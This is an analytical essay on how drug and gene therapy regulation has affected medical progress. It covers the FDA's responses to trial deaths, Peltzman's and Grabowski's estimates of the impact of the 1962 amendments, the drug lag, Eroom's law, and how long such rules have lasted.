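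In January 2000 the FDA halted the institute's trials, and the university later stopped it from running any trials in people. The university and a partner hospital each paid the government just over $500,000 in a 2005 settlement, and Wilson accepted restrictions on his clinical research until 2010.

The FDA also wrote to gene therapy trial sponsors beyond Pennsylvania, asking all of them how they monitored patients and made their products, and it inspected 70 randomly chosen trials. Lee reports that investigators had told NIH about only 37 of 970 adverse events. Some of this underreporting came from confusion, because NIH wanted reports of every serious event while the FDA asked for rapid reports only of unexpected ones related to the treatment. The two agencies then agreed on one set of reporting rules. From 2000, local committees had to wait for RAC's advice before they let a trial start,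 which in effect let RAC delay trials.

One of the changes probably helped researchers as well as patients. Before Gelsinger's death, each sponsor measured its adenovirus differently, so the FDA could not compare doses between trials. Afterwards, companies, academics and the FDA developed a common reference sample.

### The leukaemias

In 2000, researchers in Paris reported the first clear success of gene therapy. They had treated boys with SCID-X1, an inherited disease in which a fault in one gene leaves a child with almost no immune system. Transplants work well if a child has a fully matched donor, but many don't. The Paris team, and later a team in London, took blood stem cells from each child, added a working gene with a retrovirus and returned the cells. *Gene therapy for PIDs* explains that the disease was a good candidate because corrected cells have an advantage over uncorrected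 ones, so a small number of them can rebuild much of the immune system.

A retrovirus inserts its genes into the patient's chromosomes, so a cell passes the new gene on when it divides. But researchers couldn't control where the gene landed. In some children it landed near *LMO2*, a gene that can cause cancer, and the virus's own control sequences switched *LMO2* on. Other mutations followed, and the cells became leukaemic.

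*Immune Reconstitution After Gene Therapy Approaches* reports that 18 of 20 patients across the two trials survived, and most gained lasting immunity. Five children in Paris and one in London developed leukaemia between 2 and 14 years after treatment. One of the six died, and the other five recovered with chemotherapy.

The first leukaemia appeared in August 2002. After a second, the French authorities suspended such trials, and in January 2003 the FDA halted all trials that used retroviral vectors in blood stem cells. *DNA as Therapeutics; an Update* recounts that the FDA's advisers met in late February and that the agency eased the halt in April. Lee says 27 trials were suspended and that the FDA let them resume after reviewing each one. The FDA also began to require 15 years of follow-up for patients who receive any vector that inserts itself into their DNA. This response was much narrower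 than the one in 2000, because the FDA treated the leukaemias as a problem with one kind of vector in one kind of cell.

### How far the field slowed

The best record of the slowdown is the *Journal of Gene Medicine*'s database of trials worldwide. Edelstein, Abedi and colleagues (2004) used it for *Gene therapy clinical trials worldwide 1989–2004*, which gives these numbers of newly approved trials:

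| 1997 | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79 | 64 | 113 | 94 | 96 | 76 | 53 |

Gelsinger's death seems to have ended the field's growth without shrinking it. New trials averaged 85 a year in 1997–99 and 89 in 2000–02. They fell steeply in 2003, after the leukaemias, to less than half their 1999 peak, though 1999 was an unusually busy year. Part of the drop came from incomplete records. Later versions of the database show 117 trials in 1999 and 81 in 2003, a fall of 31%.

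The number of new gene therapy trials per year reached 120 in 2008, dropped between 2009 and 2012, and then rose to 163 in 2015, according to *Gene therapies development* (Hanna, Rémuzat and colleagues, 2017). By March 2023 the database held 3,900 trials, according to *Gene therapy clinical trials worldwide to 2023* (2024), up from 2,335 at the end of 2015. This increase averages more than 200 new trials a year, nearly twice the 1999 peak.

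Approvals took longer. China approved Gendicine, a treatment for head and neck cancer, in 2003. The European Union approved its first gene therapy, Glybera, in 2012 for a rare disorder that stops the body breaking down fat in the blood. The United States approved a modified virus that attacks skin cancer in 2015, but did not approve a gene therapy for an inherited disease until December 2017, when it approved Luxturna for a form of blindness. That was 18 years after Gelsinger died and 27 years after the first attempt to treat a patient.

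### Regulators, investors or bad vectors

The official holds explain little of that wait. The one in 2003 lasted about three months, and the sanctions in 2000 fell mainly on one university. RAC's new power to delay trials could hold a team up for longer, because RAC met four times a year and wanted proposals eight weeks ahead. A team that just missed the deadline would have waited about five months. But RAC discussed only novel or risky trials in public and gave the others a faster written review. Even if a team lost three months to a hold, five to RAC and another year to extra tests, the total would be 20 months. This sum leaves out any trials that researchers never proposed because the rules made them too expensive.

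American rules did not drive the work abroad either. The United States had 67% of the world's trials up to January 2004, and 67% of those added to the database between then and 2015. Regulators elsewhere may have become equally cautious, or researchers in every country may have faced the same main obstacle.

The most obvious shared obstacle was that the treatments rarely worked. Edelstein and colleagues counted 90 trials for inherited single-gene diseases up to January 2004, a third of them for cystic fibrosis, and found lasting, meaningful benefit only in severe immune deficiencies such as SCID-X1. In most patients with other diseases, cells used the new gene for a while, but the patients' health did not obviously improve. This problem predated the deaths. In 1995, a panel convened by NIH complained that researchers were overselling their results and needed to understand their vectors better.

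China's early approval of Gendicine is a partial test of what looser rules could have achieved. Gendicine uses an adenovirus, the type of vector that killed Gelsinger, to carry a tumour-suppressing gene. A permissive regulator could clearly get a product to patients sooner, but neither the United States nor the European Union has ever approved Gendicine, and China accounted for only about 2% of the world's trials up to 2015. Introgen, a Texas company, had a very similar product. In 2008 the FDA refused to review Introgen's application because it considered the application incomplete, and Introgen went bankrupt. The rules stopped that product in the United States, but lighter rules would not have made it more effective.

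The effect of investors' fear of another death is harder to judge. Biotechnology shares crashed in the spring of 2000, six months after Gelsinger died, so gene therapy companies would have struggled to raise money anyway. The number of new trials fell again after the 2008 financial crisis, without another scandal on the same scale. Hanna and colleagues think Glybera's approval brought investors back. The approval may have shown them that a regulator would accept a gene therapy, but Glybera gave them little reason to expect a profit. It cost about €1.1 million per patient, the French health authority did not recommend it, and its maker withdrew it in 2017 after almost no sales.

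Strong results in patients probably did more to attract money. In 2018 Novartis agreed to pay $8.7 billion for AveXis, whose treatment for a fatal muscle-wasting disease in babies had just done well in an early trial (Philippidis, *Investment, Incentives, and IP Drive Growth in Clinical Development*). If fear had been the main barrier, investors would probably have stayed cautious even after good results.

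Most of the delay therefore came from unsafe and ineffective vectors. The deaths made that problem impossible to ignore. The rules probably delayed individual trials by months and the field as a whole by perhaps a year or two.

### Did the rules push researchers towards safer vectors?

Most of the later successes used two other vectors. Adeno-associated virus (AAV) is a small virus that isn't known to cause disease and rarely inserts its DNA into the patient's chromosomes. Lentiviruses, such as modified HIV, are retroviruses that can also enter cells that aren't dividing. The table compares each vector's share of trials up to January 2004 with its share of the trials added to the database between then and 2015. The earlier shares come from Edelstein and colleagues, and the later ones are calculated from the totals in Hanna and colleagues.

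| Vector | Trials up to January 2004 | Trials added by 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Older retroviruses | 28% | 13% |
| Adenovirus | 26% | 20% |
| AAV | 2% | 10% |
| Lentivirus | not listed | 9% |

Researchers began work on the newer vectors before the deaths. They had been testing AAV in people since the mid-1990s and had described lentiviral vectors in 1996, but both needed years of further work. In the research that led to Luxturna, scientists used AAV to restore sight in dogs in 2001, began trials in people in 2007 and won approval in 2017. The work might have gone faster without the deaths, but the vectors that eventually succeeded would not have been ready in 1999.

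Researchers' shift between vectors doesn't match what the rules encouraged. Lee lists AAV and lentiviral vectors among those that required 15 years of follow-up, while adenovirus did not, since its genes stay outside the chromosomes. If the follow-up rule had driven the shift, researchers would have moved towards adenovirus. The 2003 hold did give people working on blood stem cells a reason to abandon the older retroviruses, but so did the leukaemias.

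*The deLIVERed promises of gene therapy* describes how enthusiasm for using adenovirus in the liver collapsed after Gelsinger's death, although some researchers went on to develop versions with all the viral genes removed. Adenovirus remained the most common vector overall because most trials were for cancer, where a strong immune reaction can even help.

Wilson's career is the best evidence that the sanctions changed the direction of research. After he stopped running trials, his laboratory isolated new forms of AAV, including AAV9, the vector in AveXis's treatment. But he had worked with AAV before 1999, so he might have found them anyway.

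A permanent ban on the older retroviral vectors would also have ruled out a treatment that worked. In 2016 the European Union approved Strimvelis, which uses a retrovirus like the one in the SCID-X1 trials to treat a different immune deficiency. Its developers had found insertions near *LMO2* in their patients too, but for many years none of those patients developed leukaemia.

### The end of RAC review and the Elevidys deaths

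NIH judged that RAC's reviews duplicated the FDA's work. It limited them to exceptional trials in 2014 and ended them in 2019, two decades after Gelsinger's death. New trials had been increasing since 2012, so ending the reviews did not start the recovery.

Deaths continued as the field grew. Four boys died in 2020 and 2021 in a trial of an AAV treatment for a rare muscle disease, and its development stalled. But researchers started 397 gene therapy trials in 2022, according to *Gene Therapy for Genetic Syndromes*, which uses a broader registry than the *Journal of Gene Medicine*'s.

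The deaths linked to Elevidys had a wider effect. Elevidys is a $3.2 million AAV treatment from the American company Sarepta for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that gradually destroys the muscles. Two patients who could no longer walk died of liver damage in March and June 2025. A third person died after receiving an experimental Sarepta treatment that used the same vector for another disease.

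In July the FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments. The company at first refused to stop supplying patients who could walk, then gave in, and the FDA let it resume shipments to them about a week later. BioSpace's opinion piece *Balancing Safety Access in Rare Disease* objects that there was no new sign of danger in those patients and that they had no other gene therapy. Both points are fair, but three deaths had involved one vector, and the FDA did not yet know why they had happened. A pause of about a week was a small harm compared with the possibility of another death.

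In November 2025 the FDA imposed a narrower, lasting restriction. BioSpace's *Sarepta's DMD Gene Therapy Staves Off Disease Three Years After Treatment* reports that the agency required its most serious type of warning, for liver failure, and limited Elevidys to patients aged four or over who can walk. The limit excluded about half of all people with the disease. Sarepta is testing whether a drug that suppresses the immune system would make the treatment safe for them.

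Sarepta suffered much more than the field did. It laid off about 500 people and moved away from gene therapy, and its share price fell by 80% during 2025. Some of that reflected doubts about whether Elevidys works. An analyst quoted in BioSpace's *Sarepta Saga Has 'Gone on Too Long' as Competitors Catch Up* said he still didn't know, even after seeing three years of data. A competitor, Regenxbio, was preparing to seek approval for a gene therapy for the same disease. Elevidys stayed on sale and brought in $98.1 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to Sarepta (2026).

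### Treatments for one patient

In the same year as the Elevidys deaths, the FDA began to make approval easier for some gene therapies. Early in 2025, doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby known as KJ, whose liver could not process protein properly. His disease belongs to the same family as Gelsinger's. Researchers from the University of Pennsylvania helped develop the treatment, a gene editor designed to correct KJ's own mutation and delivered in tiny particles of fat instead of a virus. It was the first gene-editing treatment made for a single person.

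A company can't run a conventional trial of a drug that suits only one patient. In November 2025 two senior FDA officials, Vinay Prasad and Martin Makary, proposed a "plausible mechanism pathway" for such treatments (Fierce Biotech, *Prasad, Makary unveil new FDA path for accelerating custom gene editing therapies*). The FDA followed with draft guidance in February 2026. A developer has to identify the biological fault that causes the disease, show that the treatment acts on it, and confirm that the edit or drug reached its target. It can then compare treated patients with good records of how the disease develops in untreated people. For full approval, patients must also improve, or at least show a change in a measurement that reliably predicts improvement.

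The FDA's proposed "plausible mechanism" framework changes what evidence the agency will accept but leaves the burden of proof on the developer. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances A "Plausible Mechanism" Framework For Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026) stresses that the proposal creates no new legal standard.

A further draft, issued on 27 October 2026, would let one approval cover many versions of a treatment. According to Akin's *FDA Focuses On Individualized Gene Therapy Development* (2026), once the FDA had approved the first versions, it would usually accept new ones for other mutations on laboratory evidence alone, as long as they stayed within agreed limits. It would still want evidence from patients where laboratory results don't reliably predict safety and benefit. Makary and Prasad had both left the agency by then, as BioSpace's *New FDA draft guidance doubles down on expediting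 approvals* notes, so the policy has continued under new leadership. It has not yet made the FDA predictable. In April 2026 critics complained that the agency had made surprise decisions on rare diseases that contradicted its earlier advice, according to BioSpace's *FDA bolsters bespoke therapy framework with new draft safety guidelines*.

Deaths now tend to stop a product or a company rather than the whole field. Researchers have several vectors to choose from, and patients already depend on approved treatments, so a problem with one vector no longer casts doubt on all of them. But if many personalised treatments shared the same editor and delivery particles, a serious fault in either could affect all those treatments.

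Small trials might not reveal such a fault in time. If a treatment kills one patient in 100, a trial of 20 people has an 82% chance of recording no deaths from it. A plausible mechanism doesn't remove this risk. The treatments in the OTC and SCID-X1 trials also targeted a known genetic defect, but their vectors harmed patients.

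## How much did drug approval laws slow new medicines?

The FDA's power to halt a gene therapy trial comes from a law that Congress passed in 1962 for all new drugs. Companies introduced about 42 new drugs a year in the United States in the twelve years up to that law, and 16 a year in the eight years after it. Economists have disagreed since the 1970s about how much of this fall the law caused.

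### From safety to proof of efficacy

Until 1938, American companies could sell most medicines without anyone's permission. In 1937 a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed about 100 people, and Congress responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938. Under the Act, a company had to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. If the agency didn't object within 60 days, or 180 if it extended the deadline, the company could start selling the drug.

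Senator Estes Kefauver opened hearings on the drug industry in 1959. According to *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973), witnesses mainly complained that companies patented minor variants of existing drugs and made exaggerated claims for them to doctors, so that patients paid far more than the drugs were worth. Peltzman doubts that Congress would have acted on this complaint alone. But in 1961 and 1962 Americans learned that thalidomide, a sedative sold in Europe, had deformed the babies of women who took it during pregnancy. The FDA had kept thalidomide off the American market under the 1938 law, although some American doctors had received it for experimental use with little supervision.

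Congress passed the Kefauver–Harris Amendments in October 1962. They made four main changes:

- A company had to prove that a new drug was effective for the uses it claimed, as well as safe.
- Before testing a drug in people, a company had to give the FDA its animal results and a plan for the trials. The FDA could stop or change a trial at any point.
- Automatic approval ended. A drug stayed off the market until the FDA decided, however long that took.
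- The FDA gained control over what companies claimed in their advertising.

The new controls on trials addressed how thalidomide had reached American patients, but the efficacy requirement did not, because thalidomide was an effective sedative that was unsafe.

FDA regulations then divided human trials into three phases. In phase 1, researchers give the drug to a few dozen people, usually healthy volunteers, to find a safe dose. In phase 2, they give it to perhaps a few hundred patients to look for early signs of benefit and common side effects. In phase 3, they compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients, which usually provides the main proof that the drug works.

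These steps took time, and more drugs failed along the way. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) reports that the FDA's average approval time rose from 7 months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967. In the 1950s about one in three drugs that entered human trials reached the market, but by the early 1970s fewer than one in ten did, so companies had to pay to test more than three times as many drugs for each one approved. Some of the extra failures were drugs that didn't work, which the law was meant to stop.

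### Peltzman's estimate

Peltzman, then at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to estimate how many new drugs companies would have introduced if Congress had left the 1938 law alone. He counted new chemical entities, which are drugs made of a single compound that nobody had marketed before. He assumed that companies want to have a certain number of drug formulas available, depending on the size of the market, and that each year they close part of the gap between that number and what they already have. This gives the equation:

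nₜ = a + bXₜ₋₂ + cPₜ₋₂ − kNₜ₋₁

nₜ is the number of new chemical entities introduced in year t. X is the logarithm of the number of prescriptions sold, and P is the logarithm of real spending on doctors. Peltzman averaged X and P over the three years centred on year t − 2, because a drug took about two years to develop. N is the number of new chemical entities already introduced since 1945, and k is the share of the gap that companies close in a year. He estimated the constants a, b and c from the data.

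Peltzman fitted the equation to the years 1948–62. It accounted for 80% of the variation, and k was 0.67, so companies closed about two-thirds of the gap each year. He then entered the post-1962 figures for prescriptions and doctors' services. The equation predicted 41 new chemical entities a year, 25 more than companies introduced. He attributed the whole shortfall to the amendments.

Peltzman also asked whether patients were better off with fewer drugs. If companies had been fooling doctors before 1962, demand for a new drug should have weakened as doctors gained experience with it, and demand should have held up better for drugs introduced after 1962. He used the difference in demand growth between the two groups to estimate how much money patients had wasted on disappointing drugs under the old law. He found that the benefits lost from having fewer effective drugs were much larger than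 this waste, and put the net cost at the equivalent of a 5–10% tax on all drug purchases. The article left out any effect on drug safety, the public's main concern after thalidomide.

*Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), which is strongly critical of the agency, defends the projection by arguing that Peltzman's equation closely tracked the market before 1962. The equation should then have tracked the later market if nothing else had changed. Peltzman's critics focused on whether other things had changed.

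### Other explanations for the missing drugs

The number of new drugs was already falling before Congress acted. It peaked at 63 in 1959 and had dropped to 27 just before the amendments passed, so more than three-quarters of the fall from that peak to the later average of 16 happened under the old law. Peltzman argued that the industry went through cycles and that his equation accounted for nearly all of this decline. The equation also predicted a recovery to over 40 a year for most of the 1960s. On his account, then, the law mainly prevented a recovery, and his evidence for that recovery is an equation fitted to 15 years of data containing two cycles.

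Some later accounts avoid the problem by leaving out the low years immediately before the law. A 1985 article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites critics who compared an average of 50 innovative drugs a year in 1955–60 with 17 a year in 1965–70.

Wiggins (1979), in *Product quality regulation and innovation in the pharmaceutical industry*, broke the decline down by type of drug and found strong support for the view that something other than regulation started it. Regulation could still have prolonged the decline.

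The FDA at first argued that the missing drugs were mostly not worth having. Alexander Schmidt, its commissioner, said in 1974 that the number of truly important new drugs had stayed fairly stable for 22 years. Grabowski and his co-authors replied that experts had no agreed list of important drugs, and that most academic lists showed a significant fall. They also compared how well new drugs sold:

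| Period | New chemical entities | Their share of drug sales | Average share per drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957–61 | 233 | 20.0% | 0.086% |
| 1962–66 | 93 | 8.6% | 0.092% |
| 1967–71 | 76 | 5.5% | 0.072% |

The last column is the second divided by the first. The number of new drugs fell by 67% between the first period and the last, and their combined share of the market fell by 72%. If the law had mainly stopped drugs that few doctors wanted, the remaining new drugs should each have had a larger share. Sales are a poor guide to medical value, because an excellent drug for a rare disease sells little and a mediocre one can sell well with enough promotion. But Peltzman found much the same in ratings by hospitals, state health programmes and the American Medical Association, which suggested that fewer than 10% of new chemical entities were ineffective, both before and after 1962.

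Schmidt also argued that researchers were running out of opportunities. Companies had found antibiotics, tranquillisers, diuretics and drugs for high blood pressure within a generation, and the remaining diseases were the ones scientists understood least. He pointed out that approvals were falling in England, France and Germany too. The economist Martin Baily had tried to separate this depletion effect from regulation with data for 1954–69. He estimated how the number of new drugs per research dollar varied with the law and with the number of drugs introduced in the previous several years, which he used to measure depletion. Both seemed to matter, and the law appeared to multiply the cost of a new drug by 3.8. When Grabowski and his co-authors added five more years of data, the depletion effect almost vanished and the law's apparent effect on cost rose to nearly tenfold. The estimates changed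 so much with the extra data that they can't settle how much of the slowdown the law caused.

Thalidomide itself is another possible cause. The economist Stanley Lebergott told a Senate committee in 1973 that the disaster would have made doctors warier of new drugs and companies warier of selling them. He thought this would have reduced the number of adventurous drugs even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing for the next couple of years". Toxicologists were also developing better and more expensive tests, which careful companies might have adopted without a law. Peltzman's equation contains only measures of demand, so its estimate of the amendments' impact would include all these effects.

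### Britain as a comparison

Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas tested these rival causes by comparing the United States with Britain. British companies had access to the same science and toxicology, and thalidomide had harmed far more people in Britain. If depleted opportunities or general caution explained the American decline, Britain should have had about as large a decline.

British rules were looser, however. Before 1963 the authorities mainly assessed drugs after they went on sale. In 1963 Britain introduced a safety review before marketing, which the United States had required since 1938, but didn't require proof of efficacy until 1971. The comparison divided the number of new chemical entities that each country's industry discovered and introduced at home by research spending about five years earlier. The figures below show new drugs per $10 million of research spending, in 1963 dollars.

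| Period | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| 1962–66 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| 1966–70 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| 1970–74 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

From 1960–61 to 1966–70, output per research dollar fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. So something that affected both countries roughly tripled the research cost of a new drug, and something particular to the United States roughly doubled it again. The timing also fits the law, since the American figure dropped by three-quarters almost at once, while the British one fell steadily.

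The three economists then ran regressions that assumed American productivity after 1960 would have fallen at the British rate of about 15% a year without the amendments. In some they treated the law as a single change in 1962, and in others they used the FDA's average approval time. They estimated that regulation had multiplied the cost of a new drug by between 1.8 and 2.3, and that this accounted for over a third of the total increase.

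Grabowski and his co-authors designed the test to give a low estimate. British companies also wanted to sell in the United States, so the American rules probably raised their costs too, and the test counts that part of the British decline as unrelated to regulation. But the result depends heavily on which years are compared. Britain has only two years of data from before 1962, and by 1970–74 its productivity had fallen nearly sevenfold since 1960–61, close to the American fall of eightfold. Grabowski and his co-authors suggest that Britain's own efficacy law explains the late drop. That is plausible, since productivity fell as soon after the British law as it had after the American one, but British companies could also have run out of opportunities a few years later than American companies did.

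These results suggest a smaller loss than Peltzman estimated. If companies had spent the same amount on research but the cost of developing each drug had been lower by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3, they would have introduced 29 to 37 new chemical entities a year in the 1960s instead of 16. The law would then account for between half and four-fifths of the drop from the earlier average. Its true share may be higher, because lower development costs would have made research more profitable and companies might have done more of it.

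Wiggins instead compared classes of drug within the United States in the 1970s. Companies did worse in the classes where the FDA was strictest, which a scare or a shift in the economy can't easily explain, because it tends to affect every class. He looked separately at how regulation affected the number of drugs companies got from a given research budget and the size of that budget, because a company that expects long delays may decide not to do the research. In a 1981 article based on this work, he found that regulation was holding back new drugs in the 1970s.

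Much later, Chorniy and Bailey found a similar pattern using review times for drugs approved between 1999 and 2005. Each extra three months of review in a category was associated with one fewer drug in development. The weakness of both studies is that the FDA may take longest to review the drugs that are hardest to assess, and companies may avoid those categories for the same reason.

### The drug lag

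Patients can also lose when a drug arrives late. William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, brought this delay to wide attention as the "drug lag". His 1973 paper, *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain*, compared the two countries from 1962 to 1971. Nearly four times as many drugs were available only in Britain as were available only in the United States. Of the drugs that reached both countries at different times, about twice as many reached Britain first as reached the United States first. The lag was worst for diuretics, antibacterial drugs, and drugs for the heart, lungs and digestive system. According to a 1979 essay on the Cato Institute's website, Americans still couldn't get some drugs that patients abroad had used safely for years.

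The lag lasted into the 1980s but became less one-sided. *The drug lag*, an update covering 1977–87, counted 70 drugs available only in Britain and 54 available only in the United States. Drugs available in both countries reached Americans an average of 1.9 years later, a gap that was the same in 1978–82 and 1983–87. The gap ranged from 0.8 years for drugs against infections to 5.1 years for respiratory drugs.

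An Econlib encyclopedia entry gives a more alarming figure from the Center for Drug Development at Tufts University. Of 46 drugs the FDA approved in 1985 and 1986, 72% had already been available abroad, for an average of 5.5 years. The average covers only that 72%, so it leaves out any drugs that Americans got first.

American rules caused much of the lag. Reviews took longer, and the FDA was historically unwilling to accept foreign trials as proof, so a company that had tested a drug in Britain often had to test it again. Delays could also have other causes. *The drug lag issue* (1992), a review of the research, reports that most studies found long delays in Norway and Sweden as well as the United States, and the shortest delays in Britain and West Germany. Norway and Sweden are small markets, and companies may have been slower to apply there.

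The drug lag affected American patients more than it affected the progress of medicine. If a drug reached Britain in 1968 and the United States in 1973, researchers everywhere could build on it from 1968. Because Britain had more new drugs, more of its patients suffered from their side effects. The amendments slowed the technology only when a company abandoned a drug, or never looked for it, because the American market had become too expensive to enter. The fall in output per research dollar suggests that this happened often.

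### Eroom's law

Drug research kept getting more expensive long after 1962. In *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012), Jack Scannell and three colleagues showed that the number of new drugs the FDA approved per billion dollars of industry research, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this Eroom's law, reversing the name of Moore's law, which describes the steady improvement of computer chips. Over sixty years, halving at that rate amounts to a roughly hundredfold fall, the figure Scannell gives in a later essay for the OECD.

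The decline in output per dollar began in 1950, so the law Congress passed in 1962 can't have started it. At one halving every nine years, output per dollar had already fallen by 60% by then, and it kept falling at a similar average pace for almost five more decades. A single rule change would be expected to cause a sudden drop, after which the old trend would resume from a lower level.

If the amendments multiplied the cost of a drug by 1.8 to 2.3, as the British comparison suggests, they had about the same effect as 8 to 11 years of Eroom's law, or 13% to 18% of the halvings up to 2010. The resulting drop in new drugs per dollar of R&D is easy to overlook on a chart that covers a hundredfold decline. So Eroom's law is compatible with the 1962 law having a large effect in the 1960s, but not with it being the main reason drugs cost so much more to develop in 2010 than in 1950.

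The law could explain more than this if the FDA's demands went on growing. Scannell and his colleagues do list a cautious regulator among four main causes. In their view, each drug scandal leads to tighter rules that regulators rarely loosen afterwards. The other three causes have little to do with the FDA:

- New drugs have to improve on all the good drugs that already exist, many of which are now cheap. Scannell's group compares this to a music business in which every new song has to be better than the Beatles, and the old records are free.
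- Companies tend to respond to competition by adding staff and money, and cut back only slowly when these bring no more drugs.
- Researchers came to rely on testing huge numbers of molecules against a single biological target. This is fast, but it may predict what happens in a patient less well than older methods did.

Estimates of the cost of one new drug also kept climbing. *Regulation of the Pharmaceutical-Biotechnology Industry* puts it at $138 million in the 1970s, $318 million in the 1990s and $1.3 billion in 2005. The last two figures date from decades after the efficacy requirement, and by the 1990s Congress and the FDA were trying to speed up approval.

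Output per dollar stopped falling around 2010, and *Breaking Eroom's Law* (2020), by Michael Ringel, Scannell and two colleagues, reported that it had begun to rise. The FDA approved 21 new drugs in 2010, 59 in 2018 and 50 in 2024. More than half of those approved in 2018 were for rare diseases, where trials are often small. Companies had to prove efficacy throughout this period, so the requirement doesn't make a fall in productivity inevitable.

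### How approval can support a market

The 1962 law also applied to drugs already on sale. In 1966 the FDA asked the National Academy of Sciences to review the medicines it had approved on safety alone since 1938. By 1984 the FDA had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products (31%) ineffective.

That share is much higher than the 10% or less that Peltzman found, probably because he was looking at new chemical entities. Many of the products the FDA removed were combinations of older drugs, such as two antibiotics in one capsule. Peltzman's figures show that companies introduced about 298 combinations and duplicates a year before the law and 94 a year after it. These products therefore made up most of what disappeared from the American market in the 1960s, and losing them did little to slow medical progress. The smaller loss of new compounds mattered more.

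Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, makes a broader case for approval in *Reputation and Power* (2010). He argues that the FDA's influence rests on its reputation with doctors, companies, politicians and the public, and that a trusted approval helps sustain demand for medicines. Doctors usually can't tell from their own patients whether a new drug works, because many people recover anyway. If they know some new drugs are useless but not which ones, they will be cautious with all of them, and a company with a good drug will lose sales because of other companies' bad ones. A reliable approval system removes much of this doubt.

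Peltzman had considered the same possibility in a footnote. He noted that private testing firms might not fill the gap, because many people would learn the results without paying if the firms sold them to patients, and nobody would trust verdicts sold to drug companies. A public agency could in theory raise demand by more than it raised costs, which would increase the number of new drugs.

It didn't go up, so whatever approval added to demand in the 1960s was too small to offset the costs. The sales figures also don't show doctors prescribing each new drug more readily, since the average new drug had a slightly smaller share of the market in 1967–71 than before the law. But market shares wouldn't reveal a general rise in confidence, because they would stay the same if doctors trusted all drugs more. Carpenter's argument also concerns what might have happened without strict approval. Another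 disaster like thalidomide in a country with looser rules could have damaged demand for years, and a projection from the calm years before 1962 leaves out that risk.

Large drug companies may value the approval requirement because it keeps out new competitors. Marc Law, an economic historian, notes that economists have long suspected industries of seeking regulation for this reason. An established drug company can afford phase 3 trials more easily than a small one can. The industry's support for the FDA is therefore weak evidence that approval makes people trust medicines.

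### Why regulators err towards delay

FDA officials are more likely to be blamed for approving a harmful drug than for delaying a good one. The victims of a harmful drug can be identified, their doctors know what they took, and Congress holds hearings. When a good drug is delayed, people die of a disease they already had, and their families usually never learn that a treatment existed. In 1974, FDA commissioner Alexander Schmidt complained that he could not find a single case of a congressional committee investigating the agency for failing to approve a drug, while hearings about its approvals were too frequent to count. Officials who want to protect their careers or the agency's reputation therefore have reason to ask for another trial.

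This incentive doesn't by itself show that the FDA is too strict, because approving a bad drug may really be the worse mistake. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, tried to work out how strict the agency should be for each disease. They considered a trial in which half the patients receive the drug and half a placebo or an existing treatment. Researchers summarise the result as:

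Z = (T − P) · √(n/2σ²)

T and P are the average results in the treated and comparison groups, n is the number of patients in each group, and σ measures how much results vary between patients. The drug passes if Z is above a threshold, normally 1.96, which gives an ineffective drug a 2.5% chance of passing. Researchers then recruit enough patients to give an effective drug about an 80% chance of passing. They use the same percentages for a deadly cancer and a mild complaint, and statisticians borrowed them from other fields such as manufacturing.

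Montazerhodjat and Lo instead weighted each kind of mistake by the harm it does to health, using American data on the burden of each disease. They counted harm to patients in the trial as well as those treated afterwards, and assumed as a worst case that an ineffective drug has side effects. They then chose the number of trial patients and the approval threshold that gave the lowest expected harm. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients and had no good treatment, those choices gave an ineffective drug a 27.9% chance of approval, about eleven times the usual figure. The chance was 16.6% for cirrhosis of the liver and 8.1% for heart disease caused by high blood pressure. It was only 1.2% for prostate cancer, so the usual standard is too lenient there. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), the published version, applies the same method.

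The approval threshold directly affects pace. If regulators accepted a 27.9% chance of approving an ineffective drug, a trial would need only about a quarter of the usual number of patients to keep an effective drug's chance of passing at 80%. Smaller trials cost less and finish sooner, especially when patients are hard to find.

But the FDA would also approve many more ineffective drugs. Suppose that 10 of every 100 drugs entering such trials work. Under the usual standard, the FDA would approve about 8 effective drugs and 2 ineffective ones. With the looser threshold and smaller trials, it would approve 8 effective drugs and 25 ineffective ones. The best threshold depends on how many candidates work. In Carpenter's view, it also depends on whether doctors would keep trusting approvals if most approved drugs for a disease were useless. The case for looser standards is therefore strongest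 where patients are dying, have no alternative and understand the odds.

The political pressure on the FDA can also reverse when everyone can see the harm of waiting. In 2020 thousands of people were dying of Covid-19 every day, and politicians pressed the agency to hurry. *Peltzman Revisited*, which returns to Peltzman's question with modern data, estimates that the accelerated approval of vaccines that year brought unprecedented net benefits.

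## How long do such rules last, and does acting early make them last?

For 64 years, American drug companies have had to prove that new medicines work. Molecular biologists worked under strict recombinant DNA rules for less than five years, although they adopted those rules before their field had anything to sell. Collingridge's dilemma suggests the opposite pattern. If a technology is easiest to control while it is young, early rules should last longest, because no established industry exists to fight them.

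### How early each rule came

| Rule | The industry at the time | How long the rule lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that drugs are effective, 1962 | Large and profitable | Still in force |
| Ban on civil supersonic flight over land, 1973 | Prototypes, but no passenger service | 52 years before an order to repeal it |
| Recombinant DNA halt and strict Guidelines, 1974–78 | No products, under two years of published results | About 4½ years |
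| Tighter nuclear safety rules, 1970s | Many plants selling power or under construction | Mostly still in force |
| RAC advice before gene therapy trials, 2000 | Hundreds of trials, no approved product | 19 years, the last five for exceptional trials only |

Of the four main cases, only the recombinant DNA rules came before there was an industry, and they were the first to end. The supersonic ban came almost as early and lasted half a century. Five rules are too few for a statistical test, but they don't support the idea that acting early makes a rule last.

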